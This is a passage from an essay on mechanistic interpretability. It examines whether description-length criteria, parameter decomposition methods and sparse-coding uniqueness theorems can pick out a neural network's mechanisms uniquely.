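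length = (number of active components) × (α + log₂ C)

If 20 of 1,024 components are active and α = 8, the short list takes 20 × 18 = 360 bits, while the complete list takes 8,192.

Some mechanisms may be more complicated. If two rank-one components are always active together, listing them separately takes 2α + 2 log₂ C bits, or 36 in this example. Treating them as one component of rank two takes 2α + log₂ C, or 26, because a single index identifies both. Adding up the cost of every active component gives the general formula:

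length = log₂ C × (number of active components) + α × (total rank of the active components)

Nothing in this formula ties the components to the network. An unrelated algorithm with the same behaviour might be shorter, like the alternative formula for Olah's absolute-value network. Braun and colleagues therefore add a third term, the squared difference between the network's weights and the sum of the components. Their idealised loss, the quantity to minimise, is

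loss = (squared difference from the weights) + β × (number of active components) + α × (total rank of the active components)

Here β is an adjustable weight that replaces log₂ C. Counts and ranks change in jumps, so the usual training methods cannot minimise this loss directly. The researchers instead train on smooth approximations to it.

Suppose the layer that passes on two numbers unchanged always receives one number that is zero, sometimes the first and sometimes the second, and let α = 8. With the two copying parts, only one is active at a time, so the description takes 8 + 1 = 9 bits per input, including 1 bit to identify the active part. The averaging part and the difference part are both active every time, so they take 18 bits. Treating the whole layer as a single component of rank two takes 16 bits, with none needed for identification. The copying parts give the shortest description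 because it can leave out the half of the layer that is inactive on each input.

But if both numbers vary freely, the copying parts also take 18 bits to describe, and the undivided layer has the shortest description, at 16 bits. The result also depends on α. Braun and colleagues point out that at α = 0 all components merge and the method returns the original network, while at very large values every component has rank one. They describe α as controlling the resolution of the decomposition.

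Such a definition cannot by itself support monism. If "mechanisms" means "whatever minimises the length", then finding the minimum does not show that the network had natural divisions. Braun and colleagues say only that their method could recover a unique set of mechanisms if networks consist of such a set "in a meaningful sense" and if those mechanisms add up linearly in the weights.

### Choosing between sparse autoencoders

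A few months earlier, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, had used description length to choose between sparse autoencoders. The usual sparsity penalty favours ever larger dictionaries, because they need fewer active entries. In the extreme case, the dictionary has one entry for every activation in the data and only one is ever active, which makes it a lookup table. Description length discourages this because identifying an entry takes more bits as the dictionary grows. If L₀ entries out of D are active and each coefficient takes B bits, describing one input takes at most about

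L₀ × (B + log₂ D)

The formula has the same form as the one for rank-one components. For an autoencoder on GPT-2 with 65 active entries out of 25,000 and 7-bit coefficients, it gives 1,405 bits per token (a word or part of a word). Sending the 768 activations directly at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues also consider a dictionary with an entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. They report a length of 13,993 bits for it, but they seem to have multiplied two terms that their formula adds. Adding them gives about 2,006 bits. The autoencoder still has the shortest description, though by a smaller margin. It captures only 93% of the variation in the activations, while the other two descriptions are exact.

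They also trained autoencoders on images of handwritten digits and compared those with equal reconstruction error. Dictionaries with many active entries learned small fragments, and very sparse ones learned shapes close to whole digits. The dictionary that gave the shortest description fell in between and learned longer strokes that several digits share. These autoencoders compressed images rather than a network's activations, so the result does not show whether the shortest description finds a network's own parts. Ayonrinde and colleagues do not guarantee that an autoencoder's features are the true ones.

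The paper's treatment of feature splitting bears more directly on monism. Suppose "blue" and "square" each occur in 10% of inputs. One dictionary has an entry for each, and another has three entries, for blue only, square only, and blue square. As in the earlier example of colours and shapes, the larger dictionary is always sparser. But it gives a shorter description only if the two properties occur together often enough. If they are independent, they coincide in 1% of inputs, and the two entries take about 0.94 bits per input while the three take 0.95. If they coincide in 5%, the three take only 0.86. The two dictionaries take the same number of bits when the properties coincide in about 2.5% of inputs.

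These figures come from coding each entry separately. Ayonrinde and colleagues want separate codes because they think people can only understand features that make sense independently of each other. Coding the entries jointly would give both dictionaries the same description length, since both distinguish the same four cases (blue, square, both, neither). The preference for one dictionary therefore comes partly from a requirement about human understanding, and a monist would need some reason to think that it applies to networks too.

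### When the dictionary counts

The receiver of the message also needs the dictionary. Suppose dictionary A has 1,024 entries with 20 active per input, and dictionary B has 65,536 entries with 10 active. Each entry is a list of 768 numbers, every number and coefficient takes 8 bits, and both dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well.

- For each input, A costs 20 × (8 + 10) = 360 bits and B costs 10 × (8 + 16) = 240 bits.
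- The dictionaries themselves cost 1,024 × 768 × 8 ≈ 6.3 million bits for A and 65,536 × 768 × 8 ≈ 402.7 million for B.

B uses 120 fewer bits per input, but its dictionary takes about 396 million more bits. Its total is therefore shorter only after about 3.3 million inputs. The table shows how this break-even point changes with the precision of the numbers, assuming that rounding leaves the two dictionaries equally accurate.

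| | 4-bit coefficients | 8-bit coefficients | 16-bit coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit dictionary | 2.5 million | 1.7 million | 1.0 million |
| 8-bit dictionary | 5.0 million | 3.3 million | 2.0 million |
| 16-bit dictionary | 9.9 million | 6.6 million | 4.0 million |

For a dataset of 3 million inputs, B wins in four of these nine cases and A in five, although the network is the same in all nine.

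Both Ayonrinde and colleagues and Bushnaq and colleagues leave the dictionary out of the description length, because it only has to be described once and its share of the total becomes negligible with enough data. This is reasonable for a language model's full training set, where B would give the shorter description at every precision in the table. The dictionary's length matters more when someone studies a narrow behaviour on a few thousand examples, and the shortest description of the same network on those examples may well use the smaller dictionary.

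Bushnaq and colleagues derive the precision from a limit on how far rounding may change the network's outputs, so it isn't entirely arbitrary, although someone still has to choose the limit. Rounding does more damage to components the network uses more often, so those components need more bits. If the damage grows with the square of the rounding error, a component that is active four times as often needs one extra bit.

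### How much the coding language matters

A general result in mathematics seems to help the monist here. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. This depends on the programming language, but only to a limited extent. Call the complexity of x in two languages K₁(x) and K₂(x), and suppose that each language can express any computable procedure. The invariance theorem then guarantees a constant c such that, for every x,

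|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ c

The proof uses an interpreter, a program that runs code written in another language. Any program in one language also runs in the other if you put an interpreter before it, and the interpreter's length does not depend on x.

The constant can still affect which of two decompositions has the shorter description when their lengths are close. Suppose c is 100,000 bits, and one decomposition's description is 50,000 bits shorter than another's in the first language. In the second language, the shorter description could be up to 100,000 bits longer and the other up to 100,000 bits shorter, so their order could reverse. The order is guaranteed to stay the same only if the difference is more than 2c. The theorem also concerns only the length of the shortest program, so the shortest programs in two languages could be nearly equal in length but divide the network quite differently.

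The codes that interpretability researchers use are not general programming languages, so the theorem does not cover them. For example, the formula for autoencoders includes bits for the order of the active entries, although the order carries no information. A code that specified only which entries are active would save about 61 bits per input for dictionary A and 22 for B, moving the break-even point from 3.3 million inputs to about 4.9 million. Because the saving applies to every input, its total effect grows with the data instead of staying below a fixed constant.

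The monist can answer that the best description may be much shorter than every rival. If it saves 120 bits per input whatever the language, its lead exceeds 2c after about 1,700 inputs in the example above. This is a good answer to very different rivals, but it doesn't work against close neighbours, because rotating one direction in a dictionary by a tiny angle barely changes the length. The monist would have to count such small changes as harmless, much like reordering, and then search for the shortest description that differs in a way that matters, since finding the shortest description overall would not show how much longer the next one is.

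Another answer is that a description should perhaps use the network's own operations, which are matrix multiplications and a few nonlinear functions. This would rule out many contrived languages, but it would not determine how to measure a description's length. In the formula from Braun and colleagues, a rank-one component adds the same length whether it reads from one neuron or from a mixture of 768. Counting every non-zero weight instead would make a component that reads from one neuron much shorter to describe, even though the matrix multiplications are the same.

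### Ties and exchange rates

Even with a fixed language, more than one decomposition may have the shortest description. Suppose the two-number layer receives four kinds of input equally often: only the first number is non-zero, only the second is, the two are equal, or they are equal with opposite signs. The first two kinds require one active part if the layer is divided into the copying parts, and two if it is divided into the averaging and difference parts. For the other two kinds, these numbers are reversed. With α = 8, the average description length is 13.5 bits for either pair and 16 bits for the undivided layer, so the formula favors dividing the layer but doesn't determine how. A slight change in the input frequencies would break the tie, so an exact tie is unlikely in a large trained network. But that slight change would then also change which parts count as the network's mechanisms.

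The choice of α causes more trouble in practice. Bushnaq and colleagues use a similar formula to decide which small pieces of a network's weights belong to the same component. They motivate it with two imaginary receivers. One gets descriptions for a whole dataset, already has the dictionary, and needs only the indices of the active components. The other gets the description of a single input and needs the contents of those components as well. The value of α sets how much the second receiver's message counts relative to the first's. For two rank-one pieces that are active equally often, merging lowers the total cost if

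α < (p / (1 − p)) × (log₂ k) / 2

where p is the probability that one piece is active when the other is, and k is the number of components. With 1,024 components, two pieces merge at α = 4 if they coincide more than about 44% of the time. At α = 8 the threshold is 62%, and at α = 16 it is 76%. It also depends on k, so with 65,536 components and α = 8 it falls to 50%. Whether two pieces form one mechanism therefore depends partly on how many other components there are. Bushnaq and colleagues say they did not tune α carefully, since most of the pieces were easy to interpret without any merging.

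Researchers also have to decide how much error to accept. In an exact two-part code, a bit of correction counts the same as a bit of the model, so the code itself sets the exchange rate. An approximate description does not come with one. Ayonrinde and colleagues fix the permitted error in advance and look for the shortest description within it, and a different limit may produce a different winner. (Such trade-offs can also suggest that faithfulness comes in degrees.)

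Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) make this dependence explicit in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, where they apply the two-part formula to explanations. The first part is the length of the explanation, and the second is the information needed to correct it so that it matches the network. They minimise the first part while keeping the error below a threshold that the user sets. They call the length of an explanation subjective, because it depends on the interpreter's goals, prior knowledge and computing power. To make it measurable, they separate the length needed to describe the network's structure from the length needed to relate its parts to human concepts.

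The structural cost also involves a choice, although it looks more objective. A code gives shorter names to things that are assigned higher probability, and Gauderis and colleagues recommend assigning higher probability to structures that researchers expect to be interpretable, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. This is sensible if the aim is a useful explanation, but it weakens the argument for monism, because an observer with different expectations could find a different shortest description of the same network.

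### Weights or computation

All of these codes leave open what should be described. Bushnaq and colleagues raise this question about their own method. Sparse autoencoders give short descriptions of a network's activations, and parameter decomposition gives short descriptions of the weights that matter for each input. Bushnaq and colleagues say that interpretability researchers ultimately want a short description of the computation, meaning the sequence of nonlinear steps from input to output. They regard the description length of the weights as "merely a proxy measure" for this.

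The Game of Life, which Dennett discusses at length, shows that a short description of a system's rule can reveal very little about what the system computes. Its cells, arranged in a grid, switch on or off according to how many of their eight neighbours are on. The complete rule fits in a few sentences, yet someone could in principle arrange trillions of cells into a computer that plays chess. Knowing the rule would let an observer work out every future state of the grid, but predicting the next chess move that way would take an enormous calculation. Describing the arrangement in terms of chess would make the prediction fairly easy.

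A description of the weights can be short without dividing them into parts. Running the training program with the same data and random seed may reproduce a network's weights exactly. If the data are already available, the program is probably far shorter than the weights, but it doesn't identify any parts of the finished network. A monist has to exclude descriptions like this one on grounds other than length.

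These formulas use rank to measure simplicity, which causes its own problems. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a rank-one piece that serves two unrelated circuits, which the network rarely uses together. Although the piece does two jobs, its rank is already as low as possible, and splitting it in two would not reduce the number of active pieces. To encourage a split, they add a penalty that is larger for frequently used pieces, but they warn that rank may fail in other ways they haven't identified. They write that the field lacks a principled, general measure of how computationally simple a component is. Without one, a monist who defines mechanisms by the shortest description of the computation cannot yet say which of two decompositions is shorter.

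## The argument from the weights

A monist who can't rely on length alone can ask what a decomposition should divide. Training adjusts a network's weights directly and its activations only indirectly, and the network uses those weights to do whatever it has learned to do. A decomposition of the weights might therefore describe the network itself. Sparse autoencoders instead divide the activations that result from running the network, and transcoders are a different kind of model trained to imitate one of its layers.

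### Why divide the weights

Braun and colleagues look for mechanisms among the possible settings of the weights, because training changes the weights. The vector of all the weights performs the network's whole computation and a vector of zeros performs none of it, so the vector for a mechanism that performs part of the computation should lie somewhere between them. A network can contain more such vectors than it has neurons.

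Most researchers first look for features in the activations and then try to work out how the weights connect them. Braun and colleagues propose finding the mechanisms first and defining a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. On this definition, "cat or car" is a feature only if the network has a mechanism dedicated to that combination. A function of the activations that responds to both cats and cars is not enough.

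Bushnaq and colleagues similarly distinguish activations, which are the results of computations, from the weights and nonlinear functions, which carry the computations out. In Olah's absolute-value network, for example, an output of 0.4 could come from any method of removing a minus sign, but the weights of 1 and −1 inside the two ReLUs show which method the network uses.

If a set of parameter components adds up to the network's weights, switching on all of them restores the original network exactly. Switching on only some of them gives another network with the same layers and nonlinear functions. A transcoder does not guarantee this, since its layer can be much wider and can compute functions the original layer could not. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that parameter decomposition needs fewer assumptions about the form of a network's computation.

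This is a good reason to prefer components of the weights to a substitute model, but the components' effects on the output generally don't add up the way their weights do. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(a + b − 1), where a and b come from two components. If each contributes 0.6, the neuron returns 0.2, but it returns 0 if either component is missing. A list of components leaves out how they combine in the nonlinear functions, which Bushnaq and colleagues have only begun to study.

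### Two ways to write the identity matrix

The earlier layer that passes on two numbers unchanged shows why adding up to the weights is not enough. It multiplies its input by the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Let e₁ = (1, 0) and e₂ = (0, 1). The two copying parts are then the matrices e₁e₁ᵀ and e₂e₂ᵀ, and

I = e₁e₁ᵀ + e₂e₂ᵀ

Now turn both axes by 45 degrees, which gives u₁ = (1, 1)/√2 and u₂ = (1, −1)/√2. These axes work equally well:

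I = u₁u₁ᵀ + u₂u₂ᵀ

Every entry of u₁u₁ᵀ is ½, while u₂u₂ᵀ has ½ on the diagonal and −½ elsewhere. These are the averaging and difference parts from before, and any other angle would give a different pair.

The pairs differ in how many components an input needs:

| Input | Components needed with e₁ and e₂ | Components needed with u₁ and u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
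| (1, −1) | 2 | 1 |
| (2, 1) | 2 | 2 |

For the input (1, 0), the u₁ component returns (½, ½) and the u₂ component returns (½, −½), so removing either changes the output. The e₂ component returns (0, 0), so removing it has no effect. A rule that prefers fewer components per input can therefore select a different pair when the inputs change, even though the weights stay the same.

If the inputs point in every direction, nearly all of them need both components whatever the angle, so the rule selects no pair. Methods that divide the weights therefore have to specify which components the network uses on each input.

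### Attribution-based decomposition

Braun and colleagues published the first such method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in January 2025. It starts with a collection of vectors that are each as long as the network's full list of weights, and trains them as follows:

1. It adjusts the vectors so that their sum approaches the network's weights.
2. For each input, it estimates how much the output would change without each component. It does this from gradients, which measure how much the output responds to a slight change in each weight.
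3. It runs the network with only the k components that have the largest estimated effects, and trains these to reproduce the original output.
4. It penalises active components for having a high rank or spreading over more layers than necessary.

The researchers tested this on a toy network that squeezes five features into two numbers and then reconstructs them:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W has two rows and five columns, and each column is the direction in which the network stores one feature. Only a few features are active at a time, and the network needs only the columns for those features. This suggests dividing W into five matrices, each with one column of W and zeros elsewhere. A standard technique such as singular value decomposition could not produce these five matrices, because it divides a matrix with two rows into at most two parts.

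Attribution-based decomposition found the five columns. The learned columns had an average cosine similarity of 0.998 with the real ones, but they were about 11% too short. The method also succeeded with 40 features compressed into ten numbers.

Braun and colleagues treat the single-column matrices as the network's ground truth mechanisms because they add up to W, each has rank one, and only a few are needed for each input. The method optimises for these same properties, so the result is good evidence that it can find the decomposition that best meets its own criteria, but weaker evidence that those criteria identify the network's mechanisms. Treating these matrices as the ground truth also has some independent support, because the researchers built the data from five separate features.

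In another test, a network with 50 neurons learned to compute 100 functions, one for each input:

yᵢ = xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ)

The method found 100 components that each computed one function, using the same neurons as the original network. Removing half of the components but keeping those for the active inputs raised the error only slightly, while removing the components for the active inputs raised it a lot. Some components also partly computed a second function, and this was more common when the researchers split the neurons between two layers.

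### A lookup table that adds up to the weights

A decomposition can add up to the weights, reproduce every output using very few components per input, and still be false. Bushnaq and colleagues describe one in which each data point has an invented component that gives the right output there and is labeled as the only component the network uses on that input. A last component, labeled as never used, is the difference between the real weights and the sum of the invented components. The invented components amount to a lookup table for the training data and could be constructed without looking inside the network.

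For example, take a network with a single weight of 2, which doubles its input, and suppose the data consist of the inputs 1, 5 and 7. Each invented component also has to be 2. Together they add up to 6, so the last component is −4. The correct output for the input 1 is 2:

| Components switched on for the input 1 | Total weight | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Its own component | 2 | 2 |
| All four components | 2 | 2 |
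| Its own and the one for the input 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Its own and the last one | −2 | −2 |

The false decomposition passes if one checks only the first two rows. The three components that the network supposedly doesn't use add up to zero, so removing all of them together doesn't change the output. Removing them in other combinations does change it, which shows that the network uses them. The lookup table therefore fails under a stricter rule, which requires the output to stay the same when unused components are removed in any combination, wholly or partly.

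This rule also makes it possible to combine explanations of single inputs. Suppose one set of components explains the output on one input and another set does so for a second input. If unused components never interfere, switching on both sets together will still give the right output on each input. Without this property, one could explain the output on every input well and still have no decomposition of the whole network.

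Braun and colleagues had already described a similar counterexample, with invented expert networks for particular tasks, and had adopted the stricter rule. But they could not feasibly check every combination, so their method relied on the gradient estimates and on a single run with all the supposedly unused components removed.

The rule does not exclude every rival decomposition, because the test never removes components that the network always uses and so does not constrain how to divide them. For example, if every input to the two-number layer needs both components whichever axes one picks, every pair of axes passes the test.

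### Random removals and a disagreement between methods

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced the gradient estimates with actual removals. The method divides each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents, which researchers can later group into full components. A small additional network for each subcomponent predicts its importance on a given input, from 0 to 1. The method multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between its importance and 1, and trains the result to match the original network's output. A penalty keeps the predicted importances low. Researchers don't have to decide in advance how many components each input should use.

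The table compares the two methods on the toy networks with squeezed features. The first number in each cell is the average cosine similarity between learned and real columns, and the second is the average ratio of their lengths. Perfect recovery would give 1 for both.

| Toy network | Attribution-based | Stochastic |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 numbers | 0.998, 0.893 | 1.000, 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 numbers | 0.996, 0.935 | 1.000, 1.010 |

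The researchers also inserted an identity matrix between the two halves of these networks. In the smaller network, this matrix received inputs along five directions in a plane, and a transcoder could have learned a separate latent for each direction. The stochastic method split the matrix into two subcomponents of non-negligible size that sum to the identity. Five subcomponents could also sum to the identity, but each input would then need more of them. The attribution-based method failed to recover the expected mechanisms in this network.

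The two methods also disagreed about the network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. Both divided the first weight matrix into 100 parts, one for each function. The attribution-based method also divided the second matrix into roughly 100 parts, but the stochastic method found 50 subcomponents that were active together and seemed to form a single component of rank 50. The researchers were at first unsure which answer was right, but concluded that the attribution-based method's answer was wrong, probably because of a poor choice of k.

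This conclusion rested on experimental evidence as well as a preference for one description. If the second matrix had 100 separate parts, the network should still work with 99 of them removed when only one input is active. When a stronger penalty on importance pushed the stochastic method towards one part per function, its reconstruction of the output got much worse. The monist can cite this as a case where researchers disagreed about a network's parts and found evidence that favoured one answer.

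The researchers note that the 50 subcomponents of the second matrix need not line up with any particular set of axes, because they are always active together and only their sum matters. The evidence supports treating the matrix as one component, but gives no reason to prefer one way of dividing it further over another.

### Removals chosen to do damage

Random removals test typical combinations and can miss rare ones that do much more harm. Bushnaq and colleagues found this problem when they moved to language models. In adversarial parameter decomposition, published in April 2026, an optimiser therefore searches for the removals that change the output most. They require components to have four properties:

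- Parameter faithfulness: the components add up to the network's weights.
- Minimality: as few components as possible are causally important on each input.
- Mechanistic faithfulness: every set that includes the causally important components is enough to produce the network's output.
- Simplicity: each component involves as little computational machinery as possible.

As in the stochastic method, each weight matrix W becomes a sum of rank-one subcomponents (U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + …). There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns. A remainder Δ, which training keeps small, makes the sum exact.

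For every subcomponent c at every position in a text, a separate network predicts a causal importance g between 0 and 1. At g = 1, the subcomponent has to stay at full strength. At g = 0, one should be able to remove it completely or in part. Each subcomponent is multiplied by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. If g = 0.3, for instance, the mask can lie anywhere from 0.3 to 1. The remainder always has an importance of zero, so the method can remove it freely.

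The masked subcomponents add up to new weights W′. The masked-reconstruction loss compares the output under these weights with the original output:

loss = average over inputs of D(f(x | W), f(x | W′))

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another and is zero if they are identical. Ideally, this loss would be small for every choice of r. Since no one can test them all, training uses both random values of r and values that the optimiser has adjusted to make the loss as large as possible.

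The importance penalty adds up the values of g, each raised to a power p, to keep the number of important subcomponents small. This does not guarantee that each subcomponent is simple. Bushnaq and colleagues discuss a theoretical network that contains 64 small circuits in eight groups of eight. Only one circuit is active at a time, and the weights of each group add up to a matrix of rank one. Decompositions into eight and 64 subcomponents both use one subcomponent per input, so the importance penalty does not favor the one with 64.

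The penalty on frequently used pieces (the frequency penalty) breaks this tie. For each subcomponent, let s be the sum of its values of gᵖ over all the positions in a batch of text. Its penalty is proportional to

s × log₂(1 + s)

If a subcomponent is fully important at 100 positions, its frequency penalty is about 666. Splitting it into two subcomponents that are each important at 50 positions reduces the total frequency penalty to about 567, while the importance penalty stays at 100. The frequency penalty therefore favours the 64 circuits. The eight groups and the 64 circuits both add up to the weights and need the same number of active parts, so these two criteria don't fix a unique decomposition. Choosing between the two requires an additional preference for parts that the network uses less often.

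### A language model with 67 million parameters

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters that they had trained on a large collection of text. They divided 24 of its weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, leaving out the matrices that convert words to activations and back. About 10,000 subcomponents were "alive" at the end, meaning their average importance was above one millionth. On average, 205 had a non-zero importance at each position in a text.

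The table shows the model's prediction loss (lower is better) with different subcomponents switched on and the remainder left out. The last column shows the point in training at which the original model had the same loss.

| Subcomponents switched on | Prediction loss | Equivalent point in training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| All, with random removals of unimportant ones | 2.84 | 27% |
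| Only those with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The full sum is therefore close to the original model, but the roughly 205 subcomponents that the method identifies at each position leave out much of what the model does. The model had reached a loss of 2.94 with most of its training still to come, so the small gap between the losses reflects a lot of training.

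Adversarial removals do more damage. After 20 steps of searching for harmful combinations, the divergence from the original output was 0.83. It rose to 3.84 after 80 steps and 40.2 after 320. If the original model gave one next word a probability of 100%, a divergence of 0.83 would mean the altered model gave that word about 44%, and a divergence of 40.2 would mean it gave the word virtually zero.

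The optimiser can only remove what the method has labelled as unimportant, so these results show that the decomposition does not meet its own requirement in full. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that better decompositions can be much more robust, although they do not think complete robustness is necessary or even desirable. (How much robustness faithfulness requires is partly a question of whether it comes in degrees.)

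Some subcomponents nevertheless have clear effects on the original model. For instance, the model closes the angle bracket after "< u, v" with a probability of 0.547. Removing two subcomponents lowered this to 0.046 and shifted the model's prediction towards other closing symbols. These subcomponents seem to matter more for choosing the right kind of bracket than for predicting a closing symbol at all.

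Other subcomponents span several attention heads, which researchers often treat as the natural parts of an attention layer. The heads work in parallel to move information between positions in a text. In one attention layer, Bushnaq and colleagues found a pair of subcomponents that directed attention to recent positions in several heads at once. Removing one of the pair greatly reduced this attention, while removing other subcomponents of the same matrix had little effect on average. This is good evidence that the behaviour does not belong to one head. However, other divisions of the layer might also account for it, since another set of components with the same sum could predict the same results.

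### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues replaced the model's four MLP layers (the layers other than attention) with either a parameter decomposition or transcoders. With a similar number of active parts, parameter decomposition damaged predictions less, under three ways of counting the parts. But the comparison favoured parameter decomposition because it was trained on the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained to reproduce activations layer by layer. With matched training objectives, the clear advantage disappeared, though parameter decomposition still held up better on objectives other than the one used in training.

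Transcoders and parameter decomposition differ more clearly in feature splitting. Transcoders use nearly all the extra entries in a larger dictionary, often to replace a general feature with several narrow ones. Bushnaq and colleagues ran parameter decomposition with half, one, two and four times the number of subcomponents in their main run. The number active at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and sparsity and reconstruction were also roughly constant.

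One reason to expect this is that random and adversarial masks can switch on several subcomponents together. Suppose a mechanism needs two subcomponents, but the method replaces them with many narrow versions, each for a particular input, to use one fewer on each input. When the masks switch on several of these versions together, the output becomes too large and points in the wrong direction. The lookup table fails in the same way.

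The result matters to a monist because dictionary size was one of the most obvious sources of conflicting decompositions. But a stable number of parts does not show that the parts are the same, since two runs could each return 6,700 subcomponents and divide the weights differently.

### Agreement between random seeds

Comparing runs that start from different random values (seeds) is a more direct test. If the criteria determine one decomposition and training finds it, every run should return the same components apart from their order and scale. In the toy networks with squeezed features, the stochastic method recovered the expected columns regardless of the seed. But Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many transcoder features changed with the seed.

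Bushnaq and colleagues also repeated their language-model decomposition with five seeds to compare the directions of the subcomponents. Matching subcomponents one by one can understate the agreement between runs, because two runs can split the same component into different subcomponents. For example, one run might divide an identity matrix along e₁ and e₂, and another along u₁ and u₂. If the network always uses both parts, both runs have found the same rank-two component and differ only in how they split it, which is arbitrary. A fairer test would first group the subcomponents that work together and then compare each group's sum across runs.

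Agreement between runs would show that the method reliably reaches one answer on this network, which transcoders usually don't. But runs with the same penalties also share any bias those penalties introduce. In the theoretical network, five runs might all return the eight groups without the frequency penalty and all return the 64 circuits with it. Consistent results are necessary evidence that a decomposition is unique under a given criterion, but they can't show that the criterion is the right one.

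### What the criteria leave open

The full training loss of the adversarial method is a weighted sum of five terms, and researchers choose the weights by hand. The importance penalty usually needs the most careful tuning. If it is too strong, the decomposition collapses and reproduces the model badly, and if it is too weak, too many subcomponents are active at once. A weak frequency penalty tends to produce fewer subcomponents, each doing several jobs. The number of subcomponents is therefore stable across different capacities for one setting of the penalties, but another setting could give a different number.

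Researchers also made some of these choices in response to their results. Bushnaq and colleagues noticed that some subcomponents seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, which helped motivate the frequency penalty. They offer a theoretical reason for its form but say that they arrived at it largely by trial and error, and that they are not confident their losses are the best ones. The criterion therefore came partly from a judgement that two computations were unrelated, and not from the weights alone. A monist can still see this as ordinary scientific progress towards the right criterion.

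Measuring simplicity by rank introduces another choice. Braun and colleagues want to find parts of the network's algorithm regardless of its architecture, but they acknowledge that their method still privileges layers. Rank is a property of individual weight matrices, so a computation spread over several layers can have a higher total rank than essentially the same computation in one layer. The simplicity penalty may therefore treat the two differently.

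The language-model results also concern subcomponents more than mechanisms. Each subcomponent lies within a single matrix and has rank one by construction. To find mechanisms that span several matrices, researchers must cluster the subcomponents, and the result depends on α, the setting from the description-length formula. Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used the clusters in their analysis.

The clustering method can also fail to group the parts of a mechanism that compares information from different positions in a text. It groups subcomponents only by whether they are important at the same position, and the two halves of such a mechanism may never be important at the same position.

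The order of the steps can also matter. The adversarial tests remove rank-one pieces separately, before the clustering joins any of them. If two pieces belong to one component, these tests require the output to be preserved when only one of them is removed, although removing the whole component would always remove both. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know whether this causes substantial problems in practice. If it does, a method that clustered during training could produce a different decomposition of the same weights.

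The subcomponents are parts of the original weights, but a separate transformer predicts which ones matter, which complicates the claim that parameter decomposition does without a substitute model. Based on its published dimensions, this transformer has about 540 million parameters, roughly eight times as many as the model it helps to explain, and it can use activations from later positions in the text as well as earlier ones. The removal tests limit the effect of wrong labels, since removing a subcomponent wrongly labeled unimportant should change the output. But the rising divergence under adversarial search suggests that many labels or subcomponents are still wrong.

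Finally, researchers have to decide which inputs to include. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that decomposing a model on a narrow set of texts could recover the subcomponents relevant to that set with less compute. This assumes that the parts would be the same as in a full decomposition. But in the two-number layer, a narrow set of inputs could lead to the averaging and difference parts even if the full data lead to the copying parts. A monist who relies on the full training distribution would have to explain why the weights' behaviour on those inputs should matter more than their behaviour on others.

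## Mathematical conditions under which a decomposition is unique

A preference for few active parts can leave several possible decompositions, but mathematicians have proved theorems about when it leaves only one, apart from the order and scale of the parts. These theorems are the best formal support for monism because they show that sparsity can determine the parts even when a network represents more features than it has neurons.

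### Unique codes for a known dictionary

Suppose we know the dictionary and only need to find which entries are active. Let the entries be the columns of a matrix A, and write an activation as y = Aa. The vector a, called the code, lists the strength of each entry. It is k-sparse if at most k of its numbers are non-zero.

Each y has at most one k-sparse code if every 2k columns of A are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. (If A has fewer than 2k columns, all of them must be independent.) To see why, suppose that a and a′ are different k-sparse codes for the same y. Then A(a − a′) = 0. Each code has at most k non-zero entries, so a − a′ has at most 2k. This makes A(a − a′) a weighted sum of at most 2k columns, with weights that are not all zero. Such a sum cannot equal zero if the columns are independent, so a and a′ cannot both exist.

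Take three directions in a plane: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (1, 1). For k = 1 the condition holds, because no two of them are parallel. The point (3, 3) has only one code with a single active entry, 3d₃. For k = 2 the condition fails, because three directions in a plane are never independent. The point (2, 1) now has three codes:

(2, 1) = 2d₁ + d₂ = d₁ + d₃ = 2d₃ − d₂

Forbidding negative strengths removes only the last one. If d₁ stands for "blue", d₂ for "square" and d₃ for "blue square", the example shows that a dictionary fails the condition for k = 2 or more if it includes a combination that is the exact sum of its components.

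The condition is easier to meet with more dimensions. If a layer has 768 activations and 40 entries are active at a time, every set of 80 columns must be linearly independent, and almost any 4,096 randomly chosen directions will meet this condition. Superposition by itself therefore does not prevent a unique decomposition. This improves on an older kind of result, mentioned in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that excludes superposition by assuming equal numbers of features and dimensions.

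### Recovering the dictionary as well

Interpretability researchers don't know the dictionary in advance. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) proves that the same condition can be enough to recover it. The proof assumes that k-sparse codes and a dictionary A with m entries generated the data exactly, and that the data are varied enough. Then any dictionary with m entries that reconstructs the data from k-sparse codes has the same entries as A, up to order and scale, and its codes match the original codes in the same way.

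The proof is short for k = 1. Suppose the data include a multiple of every column of A, and another dictionary B rebuilds each of these points with one active entry. Every column of A is then a multiple of some column of B. Two columns of A can't be multiples of the same column of B, because they would be parallel, so the columns match one to one.

For larger k, the proof uses the fact that points with the same active entries share a subspace. Suppose three features lie along the axes of three-dimensional space and two are active at a time. The data then lie on three planes. With enough points on each plane, any other dictionary with three entries, two active at a time, must produce the same planes. Each pair of planes meets along one of the original axes. A rotated set of axes would need three active entries for most of the data.

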